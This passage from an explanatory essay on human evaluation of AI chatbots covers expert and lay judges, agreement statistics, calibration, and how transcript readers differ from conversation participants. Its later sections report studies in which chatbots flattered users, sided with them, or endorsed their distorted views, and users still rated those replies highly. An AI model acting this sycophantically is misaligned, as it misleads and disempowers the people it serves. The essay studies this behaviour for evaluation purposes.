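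Experts can put some of their knowledge in writing. Yudkowsky, Hyderi and colleagues (2019), in *Can Non-Clinician Raters Be Trained to Assess Clinical Reasoning*, gave non-clinicians checklists and scoring formulas based on faculty judgments, and had them score the notes that students wrote after seeing a simulated patient. The non-clinicians' scores exactly matched the faculty's 87 percent of the time in a pilot and 83 percent in a later exam with 178 students. Four students initially failed that part of the exam, but three of them passed after faculty corrected the scores.

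Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest reserving faculty time for low-scoring students, which makes sense for a school that wants to avoid failing competent students. An AI safety evaluator is usually more worried about passing a dangerous reply, so experts also need to check some of the conversations that laypeople scored highly.

Laypeople can be too generous to bad answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants considered low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as answers from doctors.

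A direct comparison of physicians and laypeople is less conclusive. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, put 30 questions from a public medical forum to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Five physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as the most accurate and least harmful, whereas ten laypeople rated the three chatbots about equally for trustworthiness, usefulness and ease of understanding. Because the two groups rated different qualities, both could have been right. The physicians also flagged a made-up fact in only one of 450 ratings, so there was little outright invention to detect.

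Credentials also don't guarantee that a judge will pay attention to the most important details. *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence* (Troncon, 2006) compared physicians' overall ratings of 36 students in a Brazilian exam with the checklists the physicians had filled in. The ratings had almost no correlation (0.07) with how many of the key questions students had asked. Most students asked most of these questions, so there was little variation for the ratings to reflect. Still, an evaluator who wants to know about a particular error should ask judges about it directly.

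The best way to measure how well judges detect errors is to know in advance what they should find. Zimmermann and Kadmon trained 12 students to perform tasks in a surgical exam to a defined standard, so that examiners' marks could be compared with that standard. This is easier with transcripts, because an evaluator can insert a wrong dose or delete a warning, then count how many laypeople, generalists and specialists notice.

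How often judges notice errors also affects how an evaluator should combine their scores. Suppose each of three specialists independently has a 40 percent chance of noticing a hidden error. At least one will notice it 78 percent of the time, but a majority will notice it only 35 percent of the time. Taking the median score or a majority vote can discard the only correct objection. The evaluator can instead show any serious objection to the whole panel and ask them to look again.

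### Specialists as judges of primary care

An expert with impressive credentials can also be the wrong judge for a particular question. In reviews published alongside *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, an anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that the AMIE study used specialists to judge primary care consultations. The referee argued that specialists see a small, selected group of patients who are more likely to be ill, whereas well over 80 percent of primary care work on new symptoms is ruling disease out. The referee wondered whether AMIE's recommendations were similarly biased towards escalating care instead of waiting to see whether symptoms pass. The referee added that generalists tend to have more experience of rating learners' communication.

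A simple calculation shows why the mix of patients matters. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90 percent of people with a disease and 20 percent of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 40 percent of patients have the disease, the chance that a patient with the symptom has it is

(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 75%

In a general practice where 4 percent of patients have the disease, the chance is only 16 percent, so urgent tests that might be sensible in the clinic might be excessive there.

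The AMIE team replied that the specialists' backgrounds didn't affect diagnostic accuracy, because the examination laboratories had set the correct answers. The actors were a better source than any doctor for the patient's point of view. The team chose specialists because their experience with particular conditions made them the strictest available judges of history-taking. The specialists could also mark an escalation as unnecessary, and they applied the same standard to AMIE and the physicians, so the team saw no bias toward either.

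The last argument applies to severity but not to a preference that helps one side more. Suppose specialists give an extra point to any plan that sends the patient for urgent care. If AMIE did this in 80 percent of cases and the physicians in 60 percent, AMIE would gain an undeserved advantage of 0.2 points on average. The specialists found no significant difference in how appropriately the two sides escalated care, which is some evidence against a large bias of this kind. But a specialist who is strict about whether a heart patient's history is complete isn't necessarily the right judge of whether a patient can safely wait.

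The team kept the specialists but, because the original submission had only one specialist's ratings per case, it collected ratings from two more and analyzed how well the three agreed. It commissioned ten new cases, mostly about patients with no new disease, such as one whose constipation had cleared up. It also acknowledged that its cases didn't reflect how much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. The referee then recommended publication, on condition that the paper include a finding that AMIE did worse with simulated patients who had poor English.

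None of this shows whether generalists would have scored the original conversations differently. The team could have tested this by giving primary care physicians a sample of the transcripts. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), an early version of the study of repeat visits, again used three specialists per case. The primary care physicians who judged the video consultations for Nagda and colleagues also favored AMIE. So judges who aren't specialists can prefer AMIE too, although the system and the format had also changed by then.

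### Matching raters to questions

A credential is evidence of skill at answering a particular kind of question. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya, had 108 physicians rate the quality of care. Most were generalists or emergency physicians, and 29 were from Kenya. The researchers told them what resources the clinic had. Without that information, a physician from a rich country might mark down a treatment plan for leaving out a scan the clinic couldn't provide.

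Different people can also answer different parts of the same rubric. McLaughlin and colleagues cite a proposal to have patients score communication and physicians score problem-solving, and the AMIE study similarly gave separate questions to actors and specialists. For the chatbot that talks to Martin, the victim of a bank fraud, the division might look like this:

| Question | Who should answer it | Reason |
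|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot ask whether he had already sent money? | A trained layperson with a checklist | The answer is in the transcript |
| Was its advice on recovering the £400 correct? | A bank fraud investigator | A layperson may not recognize a wrong deadline |
| Did it make him feel foolish? | The role-player | The replies were addressed to the role-player |
| Could a worried 67-year-old follow its instructions? | Several people of about that age | An expert may find the steps easier than a user would |

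An evaluator who does this should report each group's answers separately. In Karachi, simulated patients gave an average score of 65 to the same performances that specialists gave an average of 49. If such scores were added together, the total would depend partly on how many questions each group answered.

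## How far expert judges agree with one another

A cardiologist's score for a chatbot is most useful if another cardiologist would have given a similar one. Otherwise the result depends on which cardiologist read the transcript. Evaluators measure agreement with several statistics, and the same scores can show strong agreement by one and almost none by another.

### Four measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer. If two of three judges call a reply safe and the third calls it unsafe, one of the three pairs matches, so raw agreement on that reply is 33 percent. The measure is easy to understand, but it means little when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three experts gave identical ratings for safety 98.84 percent of the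 time. Two judges who each flagged a random 0.6 percent of replies as unsafe would match about as often by chance.

Kappa statistics try to correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The versions differ in how they define chance. *Fleiss' kappa* calculates chance agreement from the judges' own answers. If they chose the possible answers in proportions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, chance agreement is the sum of the squares of those proportions. *Randolph's kappa* assumes that a guessing judge would pick each of *k* possible answers equally often, so chance agreement is 1/*k*, or 50 percent for a yes-or-no question. Krippendorff's alpha, which the VERA-MH and SAFE-Teen teams used, works much like Fleiss' kappa when the answers are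 categories.

For scores on a scale, many researchers use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations:

ICC = *V* ÷ (*V* + *W*)

An ICC of 0.31 means that 31 percent of the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality between conversations (*V*), and 69 percent comes from the judges' severity and error (*W*). By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or higher is excellent.

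ICC(2,1), the usual version for single judges, counts a difference in severity as disagreement, whereas an ordinary correlation ignores it. In the earlier example, where one judge gave scores of 5, 4 and 3 and the other gave 4, 3 and 2, raw agreement is zero, the ICC is 0.67 and the correlation is 1.

### How 82 percent agreement can mean nothing

Suppose three judges each say that a chatbot was at least as good as a doctor in 90 percent of cases. Their answers are independent, so knowing one judge's answer on a case doesn't help to predict another's. Any two judges both say yes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and both say no in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so they agree 82 percent of the time. The two kappas are then

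Randolph: (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

Fleiss: (0.82 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0

| How the judges answer | Pairs that agree | Randolph's kappa | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% yes, independently | 82% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 90% yes, with some agreement on which cases are the exceptions | 90% | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 50% yes, usually on the same cases | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A Fleiss' kappa of 0 means the judges don't agree on which cases were the exceptions, which can happen even when they aren't guessing. If the chatbot really is better almost every time, careful judges will say yes almost every time, and there will be few real exceptions for them to agree on. Randolph's kappa is high whenever most answers are the same, whatever the reason.

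Tu and colleagues reported Randolph's kappa for a yes-or-no outcome, whether a specialist rated AMIE at least as highly as the physician. Kappa was above 0.6, which they call "substantial" agreement, on 31 of the 32 axes. The exception was taking a medication history, at 0.51. They preferred Randolph's kappa to measures such as Krippendorff's alpha because specialists rarely rated AMIE below the physician on several axes. This is a fair reason, because a few disagreements can pull Fleiss' kappa or alpha close to zero when nearly all the answers are the same.

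But independent judges can produce a Randolph's kappa above 0.6, as the example shows. The figure could therefore reflect either specialists seeing the same strengths in the same cases or chance matches. To tell which, a reader would need to know how often the specialists said yes. If independent judges each say yes with probability *p*, Randolph's kappa is (2*p* − 1)², so they would need to say yes in about 97 percent of cases to reach the 0.89 that the specialists reached on empathy.

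Kappa was 0.89 for showing empathy but only 0.66 for asking about past medical history and 0.51 for medication history, even though empathy is surely more a matter of opinion than whether a doctor asked about medication. The most likely explanation is that kappa was highest where the specialists most often preferred AMIE or called a tie. Counting ties as a yes also hides some disagreement, because a specialist who thought AMIE far better and one who saw no difference are counted as agreeing.

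### From almost no agreement to 0.77

Most of the other evidence on chatbots comes from mental health, and the results vary widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two licensed practitioners rated how well chatbots used cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) skills.

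| Study | Judges | What they rated | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Six clinicians | 90 conversations, five dimensions | Training, calibration, and feedback after every 30 conversations | Alpha 0.77 |
| Mock and colleagues | Ten clinicians | 30 conversations, 22 criteria | Two calibration sessions | Alpha 0.55 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two CBT practitioners | About a fifth of 116 short therapy dialogues, 11 skills | Calibration on the rating scale | Alpha 0.23 to 0.72, depending on the skill |
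| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 doctors | 104 single exchanges, one 10-point scale | Instruction sheet with worked examples | ICC 0.31 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 single replies, eight 5-point scales | One 90-minute calibration session | ICC 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the scale |

The 0.77 in the first row is more informative than AMIE's kappas. Pairs of clinicians agreed 83 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the independent judges in the example. But these clinicians spread their answers over four ratings, so chance agreement was only about 28 percent:

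(0.83 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.76

which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

Even so, at least one of the three clinicians disagreed with the others on a quarter of the ratings. The most common disagreement, in 63 of the 229 pairs of ratings that differed, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The rubric probably contributed to this, because the most serious fault determines the rating, so noticing one missing crisis line can move a clinician's rating from the top of the scale to the bottom.

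Huang and colleagues' practitioners agreed most on how the chatbot paced the session (0.72) and set homework (0.70). They agreed least on guided discovery (0.23), or using questions to help patients reach their own conclusions, and on the use of CBT techniques (0.35). The team dropped these last two skills because it wanted to use the scores to train a chatbot.

Dropping unreliable questions improves the statistics, but it also narrows what the test covers, and these two skills are central to the therapy. The cutoff was rather arbitrary. The team kept interpersonal effectiveness, which scored 0.37, but about 23 dialogues are too few to distinguish that from 0.35. The problem also arises with human therapists. Huang and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which judges who rated human therapists on the same scale reached a reliability of 0.59.

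Examiners of medical students also disagree, even when they score physical tasks with a checklist. In *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam* (Schleicher, Leitner and colleagues, 2017), one trained examiner scored students at five German medical schools as they examined a knee or a shoulder, and a local examiner scored the same performances. At two schools, the examiners' average scores differed by as much as 10 to 15 percent on some checklists. The local examiners ranged from a physiotherapist to an experienced specialist, but clinical experience had no consistent effect on their scores.

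Schleicher and colleagues also report Kendall's *W* of 0.16 to 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. With only two examiners, a *W* below 0.5 means their rankings tended to run in opposite directions. That seems unlikely for two people watching the same knee examination, so the gaps in average scores are firmer evidence of how far examiners agree.

### When the examiner matters more than the case

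*Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* (Spanke, Raus and colleagues, 2019) compared the effects of the examiner and the scenario. Students at the University of Greifswald had been passing details of the exam to classmates who took it later, so the organizers gave each complaint two or three possible causes. A patient with chest pain, for example, might have a heart problem or only acid reflux.

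Some students might have faced harder cases, but differences between scenarios explained only 4 to 9 percent of the variation in grades at each station. Differences between examiners explained 20 to 50 percent, after adjustment for how well students did at the other stations. The strictest and most lenient examiners were more than a full grade apart on a five-grade scale.

Only one examiner watched each performance, so the study by Spanke and colleagues doesn't directly test agreement. It also didn't adjust for which simulated patient played the case, so the actors may account for some of the apparent examiner effect. Still, the simulated patients had four hours of training, while the examiners had an introduction of 15 to 30 minutes. An AI evaluation has a similar imbalance if its designers spend weeks on the scenario packs and then just email the judges a rubric.

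### Narrower questions

Judges tend to agree more when a question leaves less to interpretation. The clearest evidence comes from *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), a test of a Google system that consults by live video. Residents played the patients and then scored the consultations. In ten of the scenarios, two residents separately played the same patient, and the team used Kendall's tau-b to measure how closely their rankings of the human physicians and two AI systems agreed. Tau-b is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

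| What the residents scored | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|
| Checklist for the particular case: total | 0.92 |
| Checklist: history-taking | 0.88 |
| Checklist: triage | 0.55 |
| General question: did the doctor ask about family history? | 0.86 |
| General question: how empathic was the doctor? | 0.44 |
| General question: did the doctor explain things clearly? | 0.14 |
| General question: did the doctor address the patient's concerns? | −0.06 |

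Besides being specific, the checklists added up several items per score, so errors on single items partly canceled out. But specificity seems to help by itself, because the general questions were all single ratings, and the factual one about family history produced far more agreement than the one about clarity. The two residents also talked to the doctor separately, so some of their disagreement may reflect what the doctor said to each of them.

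Breaking a broad score into yes-or-no criteria can also help automatic evaluators agree with experts. In *RubricsTree* (2026), it raised one evaluator's intraclass correlation (ICC) with six experts from 0.29 to 0.88.

Experts may disagree on even a narrow question if it applies only under a vague condition. SAFE-Teen's clinicians first had to decide whether a criterion applied at all, for example whether a teenager's remark was an indirect sign of suicide risk. Mock and colleagues attribute the clinicians' modest alpha to real differences in judgment at this step. An evaluator could have a panel decide which criteria apply to each scenario before anyone scores the chatbot. This works best when the user's messages are scripted, because a user who improvises may raise something the panel didn't consider.

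### Calibration

In a typical calibration session, judges score the same few conversations separately, then compare their scores and discuss each disagreement. The organizers rewrite any unclear rubric wording that caused a disagreement, and the judges learn to look for details that some of them missed.

In VERA-MH, clinicians agreed much more often in the later round than in the first. In the first round, described by Belli and colleagues, 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations after limited training, and pairs gave different ratings 57 percent of the time. Agreement was highest on whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, but even there pairs matched only 48 percent of the time. Belli and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the lack of training and unclear response options. In the later round, pairs differed 17 percent of the time.

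The improvement can't all be attributed to calibration, because the team had also revised the rubric, turned it into a form with 30 specific items, and used a smaller group of experienced clinicians. Which change helped most hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants a working test, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more training or a better rubric.

Judges' ratings can also diverge again after calibration. The VERA-MH team recalculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first batch, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three, a decline well within the margin of error. Alpha might have fallen further without the feedback.

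Calibration helped much less in other studies. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists reviewed every scale, discussed what each score meant and practiced on examples, but their ICC was still below 0.30 on all eight scales. Spanke and colleagues cite earlier research in which more training for examiners didn't always improve agreement.

Calibration can also increase agreement among judges without making their judgments more accurate. If a respected colleague persuades the group that a chatbot needn't mention a crisis line until the user asks for one, the judges will agree more but will all miss the same fault.

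### What the judges have in front of them

The doctors in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study judged each reply with only the user's last message for context. Reassuring an anxious user may be kind at first but harmful by the fifth time, because it can feed a habit of seeking reassurance. A doctor who sees only one exchange has to guess whether the user has already been reassured, and two doctors may guess differently. The VERA-MH clinicians read whole conversations, which may be one reason they agreed more.

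Whole conversations aren't enough by themselves, since Huang and colleagues' practitioners read complete dialogues and still disagreed about guided discovery.

Judges also disagree less when they compare two systems, because a harsh judge tends to mark both down, which leaves the difference between the scores about the same. The doctors' ICC of 0.31 counts differences in severity as disagreement. Without those differences, the correlation between two doctors was 0.41.

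The choice of conversations also affects the ICC. Weilnhammer and colleagues deliberately picked exchanges ranging from apparently harmless to apparently dangerous, which increases *V*, the variance in real quality. If *V* had been half as large and the doctors had judged quality just as well, their ICC would have fallen from 0.31 to about 0.18. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judges are poor or that the replies are similar, and a panel that reaches 0.77 on a varied test set may score lower on a week of ordinary chats.

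### How much extra judges help

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. If a single judge has reliability *r*, the average of *n* judges has a reliability of

*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At the doctors' reliability of 0.31, three judges reach

(3 × 0.31) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.31) = 0.57

and it takes about nine to reach 0.80. If a second panel of nine similar doctors then scored the same exchanges, its averages should correlate with the first panel's at about 0.80. The gains shrink quickly. Going from one judge to three adds 0.26, and the next six judges together add only 0.23.

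In Jafari and colleagues' study, the overall ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, exactly as the formula predicts. On their least reliable scale, which rated whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, one psychiatrist's reliability was 0.087, so reaching 0.80 would require averaging the ratings of 42 psychiatrists.

These numbers apply to the score for a single reply. Comparing two chatbots' averages over hundreds of replies takes fewer judges per reply. The formula assumes that new judges would resemble the old ones and make independent errors. A precise average is useful only if the judges were trying to measure the same thing, and the 42 psychiatrists might not have been.

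### Error or difference of opinion

Belli and colleagues treated disagreement between judges mainly as a fault in the procedure, to be fixed with clearer instructions and more practice. Jafari and colleagues argue that much of it reflects real differences in professional philosophy, which training will not remove.

The paper's best evidence that the psychiatrists' disagreement is not random error comes from the scale about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, while a more lenient one used scores from 3 to 5. Of the 170 replies that the lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the strict one scored 163 a 2.

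In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and never try again.

The judges also disagreed more on some of the most serious topics. Their scores differed from the panel's mean by about 0.6 points on average for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

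This is good evidence that the psychiatrists had different standards, but weaker evidence that nothing could have reconciled their scores. All three could probably have agreed on whether a reply said that it came from an AI. The scale combined that factual question with a value judgment about how much it matters when a reply doesn't say so. Scoring the two separately wouldn't settle the value judgment, but the evaluator could then make it openly instead of averaging the psychiatrists' scores.

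The interviews are also limited because the psychiatrists explained their scores after giving them, and people can find principles for what began as a habit. With only three participants, it is hard to tell a school of thought from a personal preference. Jafari and colleagues add that the strict psychiatrist also saw the most potential for harm, which would make that person's views look more coherent. This is uncertain, however, because the paper describes 5 on the harm scale as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another.

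Mental health experts sometimes agree more closely than this. The professionals in *CounselBench* agreed well even on a question as broad as overall quality.

An evaluator can partly separate error from opinion by giving judges some of the same transcripts again a few weeks later. Judges who contradict their own earlier scores are making errors. If each judge is consistent over time but the judges still disagree, they are applying different standards, and the evaluator should ask what those are.

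Medians and majority votes can discard a lone objection and hide a lasting difference in judges' standards. If one judge on a panel of three is always the strictest and another is always the most lenient, the median is always the third judge's score. The problem with an average is that it would turn a 4 and a 2 into a 3, a score that neither psychiatrist gave.

In the VERA-MH study, 113 of the 450 consensus ratings came from a two-to-one split. A developer who sees only the consensus can't tell the split ratings from the 336 unanimous ones, or know whether the dissenting clinician thought the chatbot had done real harm.

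Publishing each judge's scores next to the median requires no extra judging and can help developers see what to fix. In Jafari and colleagues' study, a developer who saw only a mediocre average for the chatbot's clarity about its limits wouldn't know what to change. The separate scores and interviews suggest that one sentence reminding users that they are talking to an AI might satisfy the strict psychiatrist, although the one who worried about cold replies might object.

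## What a judge loses by reading instead of taking part

Judges can all agree and still miss something that the transcript doesn't show. Suppose Martin, the bank fraud victim from the sample brief, opens by saying that his savings aren't safe. The chatbot lists five accounts he can open online within minutes, then ends by warning that a real bank never tells customers to move money to protect it. Martin types "ok thanks" and leaves. A judge sees a correct warning and a satisfied user, but the person who played Martin knows whether he took in the warning.

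| What the transcript omits | In Martin's conversation |
|---|---|
| The role-player's aim and private facts | Martin had already sent £400, and the role-player was waiting for the chatbot to ask |
| What the role-player noticed but didn't type | Martin lost interest at the third account and never read the warning |
| Timing and tone | He answered after three seconds, and "ok thanks" was curt, not grateful |
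| How the reply felt | The role-player went back to the warning afterwards and found that it read like small print |
| What would have happened after a different message | If Martin had mentioned that the caller was still on the line, the chatbot might have told him to hang up, or might not |

A judge can decide whether the warning was correct without any of this, but would need most of it to tell whether it had a chance of working.

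### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the views of both users and transcript judges in a pilot of ARIA, its program for testing what happens when people use AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organizations submitted seven applications for three scenarios. The applications had to discuss a series without giving away the plot in TV Spoilers, respect the user's diet in Meal Planner, and plan a trip without inventing facts in Pathfinder. The scenarios stood in for more serious risks. For example, a leaked ending represented a leak of private or dangerous information.

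Some of the conversations came from a fixed list of prompts. Others came from red teamers, who tried to make the applications break their rules, or from field testers, who used them for ordinary tasks. Both groups filled in a questionnaire after each scenario. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and said whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.

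NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators, acting as judges, made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Four assessed risk, and smaller groups looked at the content, style, back-and-forth and usefulness of the replies. Under the plan in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), annotators were not to guess at users' intentions or perceptions unless the dialogue stated them. They also would not be told whether a dialogue came from a script, a red teamer or a field tester, although the team expected that attacks would often be easy to recognize.

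The main risk question was whether the application had violated a guardrail, by releasing something it should have kept back or by withholding something it should have shared. Before calibration, annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In another 223 annotations, they did not reach the question because of their answer to an earlier one.

Missing context probably explains some of the 111. Whether a plot detail is a spoiler depends on how much of the series the user has watched. One of NIST's scripted prompts ruled out anything after season 4, episode 22 of *Friends*, but a field tester might never say how far they had watched. The annotators had reference material about the shows, but they couldn't learn from it how much a tester had seen.

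After calibration, annotators answered "yes" 49 times and "no" 218 times, and nobody was undecided. The share of violations among the definite answers fell from 29 to 18 percent. But these 267 decisions cover at most 267 of the 508 dialogues, so part of the fall may come from which dialogues were counted. Discussion can also lead annotators to agree without giving them the fact they were missing.

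### Who saw more risk

NIST published example scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores were based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and annotations of 196 sessions.

| Application | Red teamers | Annotators, same level | Field testers | Annotators, same level |
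|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 2.24 | 3.52 | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| TV application | 3.34 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 3.05 | 3.74 | 2.03 | 3.56 |

Annotators saw more risk than testers in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the TV application, where field testers saw more. The two groups were answering different questions, so these results don't show that readers are stricter than participants. The red teamers' score combines only two items, successful attacks and irrelevant information. The annotators' score for the same level also covers problems like unnatural dialogue, which is hard to avoid when the user is attacking the application.

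The arithmetic differed as well. The field testers' score is the median of five items, while the annotators' figures match the mean of theirs. For the TV application, the testers' items scored 5.00 for unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccurate and 0 for revealing spoilers. Their mean is

(5.00 + 5.00 + 5.00 + 1.67 + 0) ÷ 5 = 3.33

which is below the annotators' 3.58. With means on both sides, annotators saw more risk in all six comparisons.

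One item accounts for much of the remaining gap between annotators' and testers' scores in field testing. Annotators gave "low-value information" about 7.4 for all three applications, but the testers' score did not include that item. Without it, the annotators' mean for the TV application drops to 2.95, below the testers' 3.33, and the two groups are level on the travel planner. The meal planner is the only application that annotators still rate as clearly riskier than testers do.

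The two groups' ratings are most directly comparable on dissatisfaction, because field testers reported their own and annotators estimated it. For the TV application, the testers' score was 5.00, only the midpoint of their scale, and the annotators' estimate was 3.06. Both groups gave the other two applications low scores, within about half a point of each other. So the annotators could tell which application had disappointed people, but they underestimated how much.

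Participants can also lack information that annotators have. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the TV application had revealed spoilers, yet annotators gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. A tester who hasn't seen the series may not recognize a spoiler that an annotator can identify from a plot summary. This comparison isn't exact either, because annotators also counted information that the application had wrongly withheld.

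### What readers can infer about feelings

More direct tests compare what people say they felt with what readers think they felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people supplied 729 of their own social media posts and marked which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or marked it neutral. Six readers then labeled each post. Agreement between the majority of readers and the writer ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Averaged across emotions, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race identified 29 percent of the emotions that writers reported, and readers who differed from the writer identified 24 percent. Language models identified 50 percent, with about the same share of wrong guesses as the readers.

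Matching judges to writers by background recovered only a little of the emotion the writers said they had expressed. The judges were reading single posts, though, which give a reader less to go on than a chat does, and having 27 emotions to choose from left plenty of room for near misses.

Overall satisfaction seems easier to judge from a transcript. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), a language model estimated each customer's satisfaction from a consumer-goods company's support conversations. For the chats, its estimates correlated with the customers' own ratings at about 0.65, accounting for roughly 42 percent of the variation. Reading can also cover customers who leave no rating, and only 6 percent had left one. The model estimated that the rest were less satisfied, at 2.91 compared with 3.62. An evaluator who uses role-players can avoid missing ratings by making the questionnaire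 part of the job.

Readers judge rapport less reliably than accuracy or satisfaction. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), 124 people read conversations about movie recommendations and rated 18 qualities as if they were the person seeking advice. With about five readers per conversation, reliability was 0.69 for both accuracy and satisfaction, but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed. Many of the other ratings also rose and fell together, a *halo effect* in which one general impression influences every answer. A rubric with 18 questions may therefore produce far fewer than 18 separate findings.

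Both sides of those conversations were human, and the researchers didn't have ratings from the participants. The study shows that readers disagreed about rapport, but it doesn't show that the participants would have judged it more accurately.

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar problem for decades through the *alliance*, the working relationship between therapist and client. In a meta-analysis of over 300 studies, Flückiger (2018) found that a better alliance goes with a better outcome, whichever perspective the rating comes from. An outsider's view of a relationship can therefore be informative. But this doesn't show that insiders and outsiders see the same thing. If two sets of ratings each correlate with the outcome at 0.3, their correlation with each other could be anything from

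0.3 × 0.3 − (1 − 0.3²) = −0.82

to 1. Each group could be noticing a different part of the relationship that helps the client.

### When users and readers prefer different models

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) shows how participants and readers can rank AI systems differently for good reasons. It introduces a framework called HALIE and applies it to four language models that are now long obsolete. In one task, 39 people corrected the models' summaries of news articles. Other people, who hadn't worked with the models, then rated a sample of the original summaries.

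| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, according to users (out of 5) | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Size of users' edits, in words | 12.4 | 16.3 |
| Summaries consistent with the article, according to readers | 65% | 89% |
| Relevance, according to readers (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.15 |

TextBabbage tended to copy long passages from the article, which kept its summaries accurate but apparently gave users more to rewrite. TextDavinci seemed to learn from each user's corrections, so the edits became smaller over a session of ten articles. A reader who sees one summary at a time can't notice this change. But users who found TextDavinci pleasant to work with could have overlooked errors that readers caught.

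In another task, people wrote metaphors with a model's help. Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful on average, but the sentences written with it tied for the lowest score from readers. The differences were not statistically significant, and only 32 users and seven readers took part, so the summaries are better evidence.

### What distance protects

Someone who reads the transcript afterwards has no tactic of their own to defend and hasn't spent twenty minutes talking to a model that agrees with them. In HALIE's crossword task, users consistently found TextDavinci more helpful than the other models, but on one of the five puzzles they did significantly worse with its help. Lee and colleagues suggest that users may have mistaken fluent, confident errors for help. Someone checking the answers afterwards would at least have known that those answers were wrong.

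Users can also like replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering, for instance by distorting the user's view of reality. Users were less positive than average when there were signs that the AI had actually distorted their value judgments or actions. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so it isn't clear which replies people liked.

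Flattery can still sway a judge who doesn't take part in the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a chatbot that readily took the user's side with one that didn't. People rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9 percent higher in quality, both after a live chat and when they considered a hypothetical one. If taking part were the main cause of the higher ratings, the live chat should have produced a bigger effect.

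Training may matter more than taking part. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Some replies comforted the writer and also endorsed the writer's interpretation of events, for example that a friend had acted out of malice. When two clinically trained raters both identified such an endorsement, a majority of lay readers noticed it in only 60 percent of cases. Neither the raters nor the lay readers had taken part in a conversation. The lay readers also found replies in the style of a friend and a therapist about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's interpretation more often and the therapist-style replies more often offered another way to see things.

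### Giving judges the scenario pack

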